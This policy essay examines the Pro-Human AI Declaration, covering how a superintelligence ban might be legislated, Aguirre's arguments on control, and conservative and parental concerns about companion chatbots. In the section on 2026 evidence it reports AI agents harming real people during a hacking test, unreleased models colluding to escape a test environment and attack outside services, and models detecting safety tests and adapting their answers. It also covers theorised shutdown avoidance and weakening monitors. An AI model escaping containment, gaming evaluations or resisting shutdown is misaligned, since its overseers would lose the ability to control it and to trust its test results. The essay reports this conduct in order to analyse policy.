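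Data Rights and Privacy resembles existing privacy laws in Europe and California, which already let people see, correct and delete data that companies hold. A developer can remove someone's record from a training set, but a model already trained on that record may retain some of the information. Removing it reliably can mean retraining the model at great expense. The principle covers "active systems", which might include trained models, but a bill would have to specify whether it does.

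Personal Liability carries the most severe penalty in the declaration. Criminal laws need the most exact wording because people must be able to know in advance what is a crime. Legislators would have to define "catastrophic harm", decide which systems aimed at children are "prohibited", and say whether an executive must have known of the danger or only have been careless. Dawn's summary described liability for executives whose products cause "serious harm", a lower threshold that would put many more executives at risk of prosecution.

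The broad aims could serve as a bill's statement of purpose, but little more. Shared Prosperity is compatible with a tax on AI companies, a public dividend, higher wages, or low taxes and faster growth. Avoiding Enfeeblement would need a measure of when help makes a person weaker. Calculators weaken mental arithmetic, but few people would want to ban them.

### What a law against superintelligence would have to define

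The "No Superintelligence Race" principle is worded like a statute with conditions, but a legislator would have to settle at least three questions it leaves open before enacting it.

The first difficulty is where to set the threshold, because the declaration does not define superintelligence and FLI's own definitions have varied. A legislator would need to specify a list of tasks, a group of people for comparison, and how far a system must outperform them. Even then, the principle forbids *development*, and nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. By the time a test showed that a company had crossed the threshold, the company would already have broken the law, and the danger the law was meant to prevent might already exist.

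So a workable bill would probably use a proxy that regulators can measure beforehand, such as the computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this for a milder purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such thresholds become outdated as better methods produce the same ability with less computing. They can also miss systems that are dangerous only in combination. Aguirre warned in New Orleans that many human-level systems working together could rapidly improve themselves into something stronger and harder to control.

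The prohibition is also narrower than what Aguirre himself wanted. His March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which has the same title as the New Orleans event, argued for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. The declaration does not ban AI that matches people at most tasks, although Independent Oversight could stop individual projects.

Somebody would then have to judge whether a "broad scientific consensus" exists. Congress could give the job to an agency, a panel of the National Academies of Sciences or an international body like the one that assesses climate research. Whichever body it chose would need to decide who counts as a scientist. Many of the people who know most about the largest AI systems work for the companies that want to build them, so excluding them would reduce bias but also lose expertise. The body would also need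 to know whether it was judging superintelligence in principle or a specific company's plan. It is unclear what evidence could convince the scientists unless someone built at least part of the forbidden system.

"Strong public buy-in" is the hardest condition to write into law. The United States has no national referendum. If a vote in Congress counted as buy-in, the condition would add almost nothing, since Congress can already repeal its own laws. A poll would be cheap, but its result would depend on how the question was worded. When the Future of Life Institute tested this principle on voters in February, it replaced "buy-in" with "support" (*New Poll*, 2026). A legislator would have to specify the wording, the required percentage and how long the majority had to last. The legislator would also have to decide which public counts, because a superintelligence built in California would affect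 people who have no vote there.

A bill that addressed these problems might require a license for training above a certain amount of computing power, have an expert agency report on safety, and require a separate vote of Congress before any license was issued. It would take a familiar legal form and keep much of the principle, but it would need its own penalties. The declaration's criminal penalties apply to catastrophic harm and to systems aimed at children, so an executive who illegally built a superintelligence without causing harm would not face them.

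### What signers agree to

Signers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles and do not commit to any action, such as lobbying or voting for them or following them in their own work. Agreeing with the spirit of a vague principle leaves more room for disagreement about policy than agreeing with the spirit of a concrete one. A conservative can accept the spirit of Shared Prosperity and oppose every tax that progressives propose to achieve it, but someone who wants courts to recognize AI systems as persons would find it much harder to accept the spirit of No AI Personhood. A signature is therefore better evidence of support for the concrete principles than for any particular reading of the vague ones.

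Even the concrete principles may not have every signer's support. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed, but this does not prove that it wants prison sentences for AI executives. Most signers left no comment. On the list that the Future of Life Institute displayed in the spring, Project Liberty Institute was the only organization with an explanation beside its name.

People who signed through the campaign group Ekō agreed to even less. The form on Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* page mentions only the five themes, in slightly different wording, and links to the principles. Ekō's appeal is also more partisan. It attacks Elon Musk and Altman by name, while the declaration names no company or person. Ekō was hoping for a million signatures, and adding them to the direct signatures would mix two different kinds of endorsement.

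### Where the principles conflict

Some of the principles would be hard to carry out together. The prohibition on superintelligence ends when scientists and the public agree, but the ban on autonomous self-improvement has no end date. Neither does the requirement that people be able to understand and override AI systems, which may be impossible with a machine that outperforms them at nearly everything. These two principles might still forbid superintelligence even if both conditions for allowing it were met. Signers who want a permanent ban may see that as an advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with a conditional prohibition.

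Requiring labels raises a free-speech problem. American courts generally let governments require sellers to disclose plain facts about a product, but they are more suspicious of laws that make people add statements to political or artistic speech. A required label would probably survive a challenge on a customer-service chatbot but might not on an AI-assisted political cartoon. The Liberty principle does not help, because it restrains AI from curtailing speech and does not address what lawmakers may do.

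The coalition also wants a strong overseer but doesn't trust government, the most obvious candidate. Independent Oversight calls for "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override, not industry self-regulation". Only governments can grant that kind of authority over private companies, yet the principle on democratic authority rejects unilateral government decrees, and Trustworthiness warns of authoritarian interests. Some signers are blunter. In Hardin's press release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accused both Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. A signer with that view has good reason to worry about who would appoint the overseers.

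An independent commission might ease the worry, but the declaration does not describe one. Strict oversight could also work against No AI Monopolies unless the rules apply only to the largest systems. A company with thousands of lawyers and engineers can afford reviews and audits that would put a small competitor out of business.

The principles are hardest to reconcile for professional services such as therapy. No Deceptive Identity requires AI to state that it is "not a professional", while AI Loyalty would hold AI to professional duties when it does professional work. These are compatible if a system can owe a patient a therapist's duties without claiming to be a therapist. But a system that must report suspected abuse or recognize a suicidal user has to collect and interpret information about that user's state of mind, and Psychological Privacy forbids AI to "exploit" such information.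 Lawmakers would have to distinguish exploitation from care, which is difficult because a company selling a therapy app does some of both.

AI Loyalty is also in tension with No AI Personhood, because its wording places duties on AI systems. The simplest solution is to treat these as duties of the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* instead defends letting courts reason about AI systems in their own right, without translating everything a system does into a human action. Duties alone would not make a machine a full legal person, but signers who fear a blurred line between people and machines would probably still prefer to keep the duties with the company.

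### What the principles leave out

Autonomous weapons are the most surprising omission. In *The Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), FLI and its partners had said that countries should avoid an arms race in such weapons. A drone that chooses and kills a person without a human decision would conflict with Meaningful Human Control, but that principle is broad and does not mention war. FLI was following the subject, since its newsletter about the declaration also covered the reported use of AI to plan strikes in the Iran war and the death of a 20-year-old student in a 2024 American strike in Iraq. According to the newsletter, this was the first time a government had officially accepted killing a civilian in an AI-enabled attack.

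The declaration doesn't address copyright either, although its preamble lists "creators" first among the people AI would replace. Data Rights and Privacy covers personal data, which usually doesn't include published novels or recorded songs, so it could be of little help to a writer whose books a company used for training. FLI had earlier campaigned to ban deepfakes, but the declaration requires only a label, so a clearly labeled fake video of a real actor would comply with the labeling principle.

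The declaration gives workers no right to bargain over AI at their workplace. The closest principle, on democratic authority, concerns society as a whole rather than individual employers. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute covered this in its own supplemental statement. No principle mentions bias or equal treatment either, although Richardson reports that participants in New Orleans had talked about people affected by algorithmic decisions on jobs and loans. A coalition of progressives and Trump supporters may have found discrimination too divisive a subject, but no public record confirms this.

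*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has no principle on electricity, water or land, although energy use was already a political issue when it came out. That month, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed safeguards. More than 100 communities had adopted similar moratoriums, and FLI's newsletter cited a rise in electricity costs of nearly 7% over the previous year. Ekō also complains about energy bills on its petition page for the declaration.

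The declaration does not mention other countries or international agreements, but Aguirre proposes international cooperation in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*. Such cooperation would matter most for superintelligence, since an American prohibition would not by itself stop a laboratory in another country.

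## The case from AI researchers: keep control and prohibit superintelligence

The declaration contains demands about control and superintelligence but few reasons for them. Anthony Aguirre had set out the reasons in 2025, in his essay *Keep the Future Human* and a later paper, *Control Inversion*. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom Hardin lists among the declaration's first signers, had made parts of the case before him. Aguirre cites Bengio's warnings about machines smarter than people and Russell's book *Human Compatible* on why capable AI would seek power.

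The researchers argue that AI gives its owner power when used as a tool, but that overseers lose power to a system more capable than they are. Because competition pushes companies to build such systems anyway, they conclude that governments should forbid them until someone shows that people can keep control.

### When AI stops being a tool

Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as combining high autonomy, broad generality, and intelligence that matches or exceeds that of the best people. A system that lacks one of these can still be very useful. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot that only converses can discuss almost anything but does nothing until asked. He calls such systems tools and thinks people could stay in charge of them.

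*Control Inversion* defines being in charge of a system as people's ability to understand it, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The Meaningful Human Control and Off-Switch principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* together require all five.

Aguirre expects a superintelligence to resist human control, and to be faster and more strategic than the people trying to restrain it. Almost any goal, even an innocent one such as reducing pollution, is easier to reach with more resources and no danger of a shutdown, so a capable system would tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down without anyone asking it to. Developers can train a model to behave as if it cared about people, but he argues that they have no method, even in theory, for making it reliably care.

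A well-meaning system would cause a different problem. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive slept for eight hours, a staff that never slept would work for 400, or ten working weeks. Even without rebelling, they would find ways to proceed without their boss, because waiting for decisions would slow them down so much. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* and wrote that such arguments "are getting harder to rebut" (Clark, 2025). Anthropic is one of the companies in the race that Aguirre wants to stop.

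Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of control theory. It holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many settings as the thing it controls has ways of varying. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, he argues, the fern would have no meaningful control.

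He writes that this "approaches a mathematical fact", while conceding that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. The claim still seems too strong. A thermostat can keep a room's temperature steady without tracking every air molecule, because temperature is all it has to control. People might likewise enforce a few vital limits on a machine they did not otherwise understand. But a room does not resist control, so the case depends much more on whether a superintelligence would resist or outpace its overseers than on Ashby's law.

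The case also depends on how much control matters for its own sake. Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment, which roughly means that an AI system has good aims. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to mix a poison is behaving well, but it is not obeying its user. He accepts that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be good for people to live in, but says "it wouldn't be our world". A signer who agrees that "Humanity must remain in control" would have to reject that world, although someone who cares only about how well people live could accept it.

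Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute is similarly alarmed in *ASI existential risk* (2025), but he starts from nearly the opposite premise. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would *give* people, since it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. On this view, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. The declaration's prohibition addresses both worries, because it requires scientists to agree that development can be safe as well as controllable.

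### Why companies would build it anyway

Aguirre argues that companies and governments want to build superintelligence, which could take power away from them, because they misjudge the technology and fear one another. Companies hope to capture a share of what employers now spend on labor, in a world economy of about $100 trillion. Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. AI customers face similar pressure. Executives and military commanders whose rivals let AI make faster decisions have to do the same, until the human's job is to click "yes, go ahead".

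This fear lasts only as long as those racing think somebody can win. Aguirre points to the late Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders realized that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker, and agreed to reduce their arsenals. He hopes governments will come to see superintelligence the same way.

His case therefore depends on the claim about absorbing power. If governments believe it, each has a selfish reason to stop, but if they think the winner would keep control, each has a reason to sign a ban and then cheat.

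Many people inside the companies agree that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which makes this point and describes "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The number of signers later passed 1,300. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each fears being the only one to do so.

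The employees asked for much less than the declaration does. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask it to prohibit anything.

### From the argument to the principles

Aguirre makes his policy proposals in *Keep the Future Human* rather than in *Control Inversion*, and some are close to the declaration's. He thinks it would be wise to forbid AI that replicates itself, improves itself autonomously or is meant to escape confinement. The declaration's No Reckless Architectures principle covers much the same systems.

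He also explains why the declaration's Independent Oversight principle calls for review before development. A company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it. Once the system's abilities have spread, reversing that is nearly impossible.

The Off-Switch principle makes sense for systems that cannot stop people from using the switch. Aguirre doubts that a superintelligence would be one of them, so he wants to prohibit it rather than regulate it like other powerful AI.

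Some groups would go further. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would send all work on the most advanced AI through a single international body. Aguirre also endorses that plan but expects it to require even more political will than his own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI work around the world.

### AI that does AI research

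The ban on autonomous self-improvement conflicts with what the leading companies are trying to do. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In a 2026 report on the employees' letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wrote that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will do all such work by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, predicted that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

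The principle forbids only systems designed to improve themselves *autonomously*, so the 26% figure does not show that Anthropic is breaking it. The figure is the company's own measurement, and a system can lead a piece of work and still need human approval. But several companies openly say that they want to automate AI research, so they could hardly claim that the ability had emerged by accident. A regulator would have to decide when assistance becomes autonomy, perhaps by checking how often a person is able to stop the next step and understands it well enough to do so.

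*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recounts that, before the declaration, scientists from several countries had called for a red line and Google DeepMind had treated AI that speeds up AI progress as a risk in the wrong hands.

It is uncertain how fast automated research would lead to superintelligence. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes an experiment in which researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent handled the engineering but committed early to a narrow set of ideas and struggled to abandon approaches that were not working. The people who wrote the papers graded its work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts.

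Two papers are a tiny sample, and companies have since released stronger models. In the same newsletter, Clark reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. People had already chosen those problems, so the results do not settle whether AI can choose good ones.

The figures on overall progress also conflict. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest its recent Mythos models set a new, higher trend. But as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speedup in its independent measurements.

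### Evidence from 2026 on control

Aguirre's argument is about machines more capable than any that exist, so researchers can use today's systems to test only a weaker premise, that developers do not know how to keep AI reliably under control. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports that premise.

Much of that evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Companies therefore use monitors, often other AI models, to review an agent's actions and written reasoning and to block harmful steps. AISI's researchers found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

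During one of AISI's own tests of hacking ability, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents at different organizations. According to IFP, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July to break out of a closed test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

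Test results are also becoming harder to trust. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may behave as evaluators want and then act differently with real users. This is a serious problem for the declaration's review principle, since reviewers would need evidence that a system had not changed its behavior because it was being tested.

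Some evidence points the other way. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The result is also stronger evidence about stopping people from misusing a model than about stopping a model from acting on its own.

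After its own incident, AISI was still able to pause its riskiest hacking evaluations, tighten internet access, add live monitoring and then resume most of its testing. The incidents show that developers cannot reliably predict what their systems will do, but not that a more capable system would be impossible to stop.

### Defining the ban and enforcing it

Superintelligence is hard to define, which might make a prohibition unworkable. Aguirre would therefore regulate what it takes to build it, by capping the computation used to train a system and the speed at which the system could run. These limits would be simple to state and would affect only a few large companies.

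He acknowledges that computation is only a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He illustrates how quickly such limits could go out of date with a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, regulators would have to lower a cap about a hundredfold in five years to keep it equally strict.

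IFP would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research, which would avoid the need to define superintelligence. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computers to safety work or to useful applications of existing AI. This approach would be easier to adjust as evidence came in, but nobody has set the thresholds yet. It would also permit much faster progress than today's, so for anyone who accepts Aguirre's view of where that progress leads, it is a poor substitute for a prohibition.

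Enforcement across borders is harder, because a developer can respond to a national ban by moving abroad. *Keep the Future Human* relies on the fact that few companies control the production of advanced chips. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Governments could require manufacturers to build in controls that limit how many chips can be linked together, or that stop a chip from working unless its license is renewed.

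Inspectors could also verify where a chip is. A monitoring station would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond must be within about 150 kilometers of the station. Inspectors could check this without seeing the owner's data or model.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of such a system. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement the employees signed, says the world lacks the tools to pace AI deliberately, and IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to coordinate test sites and the construction of a fully verifiable data center. These positions are compatible because the parts may exist even though nobody has yet put them together into a system that rival governments would trust. Those governments are even further from an agreement. According to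 TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Chinese critics called even the proposal for pacing a "Cold War tactic".

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has a more limited aim than a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. A delay needs many of the same measures as a ban. The main difference is that a delay ends on a set date, whether or not scientists have learned how to control superintelligence by then.

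### A consensus that may never come

The declaration sets conditions for lifting its prohibition but no end date, and critics may suspect that nobody will meet those conditions. Some of Aguirre's writing supports that suspicion. If controlling a superintelligence is close to mathematically impossible, it is hard to see what evidence could change his mind.

However, he allows in *Control Inversion* that developers might reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, whose behavior they can prove mathematically, if they expanded their abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require developers to reverse almost all of their current priorities and practices.

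A very long ban would have drawbacks. IFP warns that slowing the most advanced AI could delay cures for diseases and economic growth. Aguirre replies that AI tools can provide many of the benefits, and that people should ask whether getting the rest sooner is worth the risk. Nobody knows how much of the promised medicine and science requires superintelligence, so it is unclear how much of it a ban would delay.

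### Whether safety research needs advanced models

Several developers hope to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe, and there is some evidence that AI can help. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. If better models are better at safety research, a ban could keep scientists from learning what they need to know before it can be lifted.

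Aguirre thinks the plan is circular, because people would have to trust one AI system before relying on it to make a stronger one trustworthy. He returns to the fern, which now charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the outcome would depend on whether the people running the company cared about ferns. Nielsen also argues that much alignment work speeds up progress toward dangerous capabilities, whatever the researchers intend.

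The prohibition on superintelligence would leave researchers plenty to study. The models in Anthropic's experiment were not superintelligent, so scientists could keep using them and examining their failures for years. The ban on autonomous self-improvement could be more restrictive, since it might also cover AI systems that design safer successors. Regulators would have to permit that safety work without letting companies relabel ordinary development as safety research.

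## The case from faith, family and conservative groups: children, human bonds and no AI personhood

Religious leaders, family-policy groups and bereaved parents signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* largely because of chatbots that children already use, whereas Aguirre's case is mostly about machines that nobody has built yet. Many of these signatories also want the law never to treat a machine as a person, however capable or safe it becomes.

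### Why they signed

Walter Kim, who signed as president of the National Association of Evangelicals, argues from the Book of Genesis. Kings in the ancient Near East used the image of God to justify their power, but Kim (2026), in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, writes that Genesis gives that status to everyone, "slave and sovereign" alike. If people's worth comes from God, they do not lose it when a machine reasons better than they do, and the machine does not gain it. Kim isn't against AI, and thinks regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". His association had already joined other faith groups in asking Congress to ensure that chatbots do not reinforce self-harm or addiction.

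Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders puts more weight on American power. In a May 2025 letter to Trump, he and other Christian leaders wrote of the AI race, "We must win" (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). They wanted AI to advance faster but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Less than a year later, Moore signed the declaration, which would prohibit a race to superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if the race America must win is to build useful tools.

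The Catholic signers include Father Michael Baggot, who teaches bioethics at a pontifical university in Rome. The Jewish signers include Rabbi Geoff Mitelman of Sinai and Synapses and DZ Kalman of the Shalom Hartman Institute. None of them left a comment beside their name, so the best guide to what the two faiths agree on is a joint statement that Christian and Jewish leaders, including Kim and Moore, signed in Rome in October 2025. It called for AI that preserves human dignity, prevents harm and stays under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

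Pope Leo XIV made a related argument in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, on human dignity and AI. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* noted that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on the Industrial Revolution. *In Magnifica Humanitas, Leo Defends the Human Person*, a conservative reading in First Things, stresses the pope's defense of families, churches and local communities. It also warns that if people are only advanced computers, better computers will always make them look obsolete. The declaration's religious signers hold similar beliefs, but there is no known formal link between the encyclical and the declaration. The Vatican was not among the organizations that had signed by May, and Kim praised the encyclical without connecting it to the declaration.

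Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies bases his case on what technology has done to households. He wrote *A Future for the Family*, a 2025 statement in First Things, with Clare Morell and three others, and Ryan Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center endorsed it. Toscano, Morell and Anderson later signed the declaration. The statement blames technology for weakening parents' authority, turning children's data and relationships into commodities, and sending abroad the jobs that once supported working-class marriages. It opposes AI sexual companions and favors slowing automation where it threatens a "family wage". It also opposes surrogacy and radical life extension, which many of the declaration's progressive signers would not.

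In March 2025, *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Hayden, 2025) praised the Trump administration for mentioning human flourishing in its AI policy. A year later, Toscano accused the same administration of pursuing a transhumanist project.

Joe Allen, the former War Room correspondent, has made transhumanism his main subject, as Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming* describes. Glenn Beck, who founded Blaze Media, warned in his 2023 book *Dark Future* that business and political elites would use new technology, including AI, to control everyone else. Steve Bannon talks more about jobs. In May 2026, he was among more than 60 Trump allies who asked the president for "mandatory testing and government approval" of AI models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The demand was unusual for a movement that distrusts federal agencies, and it went against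 the prevailing view in Trump's White House.

The bereaved parents say that companies sold their children unsafe products. Megan Garcia, who runs the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, lost a son who had become attached to a chatbot. Julianna Arnold of Parents RISE! and Maurine Molak of David's Legacy Foundation lost children to harms they connect with social media, and they see the same business model in AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends, partners or confidants.

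A company could in principle satisfy these parents by making its product safe, but Toscano would probably still object to a perfectly safe companion if teenagers preferred it to their friends. The notes to the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)* mention his view that a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm a child's growth, presumably because children learn from people who sometimes get bored or annoyed with them.

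### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, who began using Character.AI in 2023. On the service, people talk with AI characters, and he grew attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the characters had engaged her son in sexual conversations and that one had posed as a therapist. She also accused Character Technologies of designing the characters to seem human without adequate safeguards for children.

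The company asked the federal court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) recounts its lawyers' argument that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". Ehrett, a lawyer writing for the Institute for Family Studies, thinks such a defense implies something very close to personhood for AI. That goes too far, because the company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, and a court can protect readers or listeners without treating whatever produced the words as a person.

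Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", but said she might rule differently later. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights.

Her ruling on product liability may matter more to other families. Product liability law lets an injured person sue over a defective product, but courts have often refused to apply it to ideas, such as those in a book or film. Conway let Garcia treat the app as a product when she complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not when she complained about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to make for a chatbot, because its design determines much of what it says.

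Character Technologies barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling shows that such a case can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, but it does not bind other courts. No jury decided the case, and nobody has proved what caused Sewell's death. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* states that a chatbot "convinced the boy to kill himself", but Garcia would have had to prove that.

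### How common companions are, and what harm they do

The most quoted figures on use come from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, as UT Austin Computer Science notes. Brookings cites much lower figures from another report, in which 18% of teenagers used chatbots for advice on personal issues and 15% for companionship. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a teenager who tried a companion only out of curiosity would count toward the 72% but not the 15%.

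Harm is harder to measure. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke to it and whether the conversations were personal. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent, so loneliness may have been a cause of the heavy use as well as a result of it.

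There is also evidence that companion chatbots have benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that a session with one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A 2026 review in Psychiatric Times says people with autism or social anxiety can use them to practice conversation. It also describes users who became dependent and grieved when an app shut down, and chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors.

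The two experiments tested adults, so they are weak evidence about children, the group the declaration is most meant to protect. By December 2025, about 1,200 people, including leading psychiatrists, had signed an open letter on children and AI companions, which was reprinted in Psychiatric Times (2025). They argued that companions exploit attachment, the bond through which children develop, whereas social media had exploited children's attention. The theory is plausible, and clinicians and parents have described cases that fit it. According to The Fulcrum, one mother testified at a hearing in Congress that her son bit her hand when she tried to take his phone to find out why he was withdrawing from the family. Such cases show that serious harm can accompany heavy use, but they don't show how often chatbots cause it.

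Some risks can be addressed without long study. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) recounts how Reuters discovered an internal Meta policy that had allowed the company's chatbots to engage in "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta could have forbidden such conversations without waiting for evidence on loneliness.

### Testing chatbots like drugs

A drug company usually tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on several hundred patients and finally on up to a few thousand. It compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

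The chatbot equivalent of laboratory work would be simulated conversations, in which testers or other AI models play a lonely 13-year-old or a user in crisis. These would run over weeks of messages, since a chatbot that responds safely on the first day may not do so after a long relationship. Researchers would then give the chatbot to some volunteers and not to others, and compare the two groups' mental health using standard questionnaires.

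The trials would have to be large. In a 2023 government survey, about 20% of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Suppose a chatbot raised that to 22%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 22% at the conventional standard of evidence. Deaths are far rarer. If one teenager in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, roughly the American rate for older teenagers, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect a doubling. So testers would have to measure suicidal thoughts and other warning signs, and regulators would have to keep watching for deaths after release.

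Drug regulators have faced this problem before. Antidepressants were already on the market, but individual trials in children and teenagers had been too small to settle whether the drugs increased suicidal thinking or behavior. In 2004 the Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 participants. It found suicidal thinking or behavior in about 4% of those taking the drugs and 2% of those taking a placebo, though nobody in the trials had died by suicide. The agency ordered its strongest warning on the labels.

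Chatbots are harder to test than drugs for two reasons. A drug's formula stays the same, while a company can change a chatbot every few weeks, so lawmakers would need to define which changes require new tests. It would also be unethical to test a possibly harmful chatbot on suicidal children, and simulated children can only partly replace them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors light regulation, objects to restrictions on AI companions. In *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), it argues that bans would require intrusive age checks, block legitimate uses and often cover general chatbots too. A testing rule would also often cover general chatbots, because services such as ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI offer companion features. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026),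 ITIF favors better parental controls instead, since families differ in what they want for their children. This is close to a conservative argument for parents' authority. But Garcia and other parents say they did not know what the chatbots were doing, and parents are unlikely to use controls against a danger they do not know about.

### Laws on AI companions

By December 2026, several states regulated companion chatbots, but the main laws in force did not require anything like a drug trial. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for children, such as reminders to take a break and measures against sexual content. Californians injured by a violation can sue.

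Tennessee passed a narrower law that matches part of the declaration's No Deceptive Identity principle. Since 1 July 2026, it has barred companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, and LexBlog (2026) notes that individuals can sue over violations. Governors in Oregon and Idaho also signed chatbot laws in spring 2026, according to LexBlog. Nebraska's legislature approved one 49 to 0 in April, but AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that it takes effect only in July 2027.

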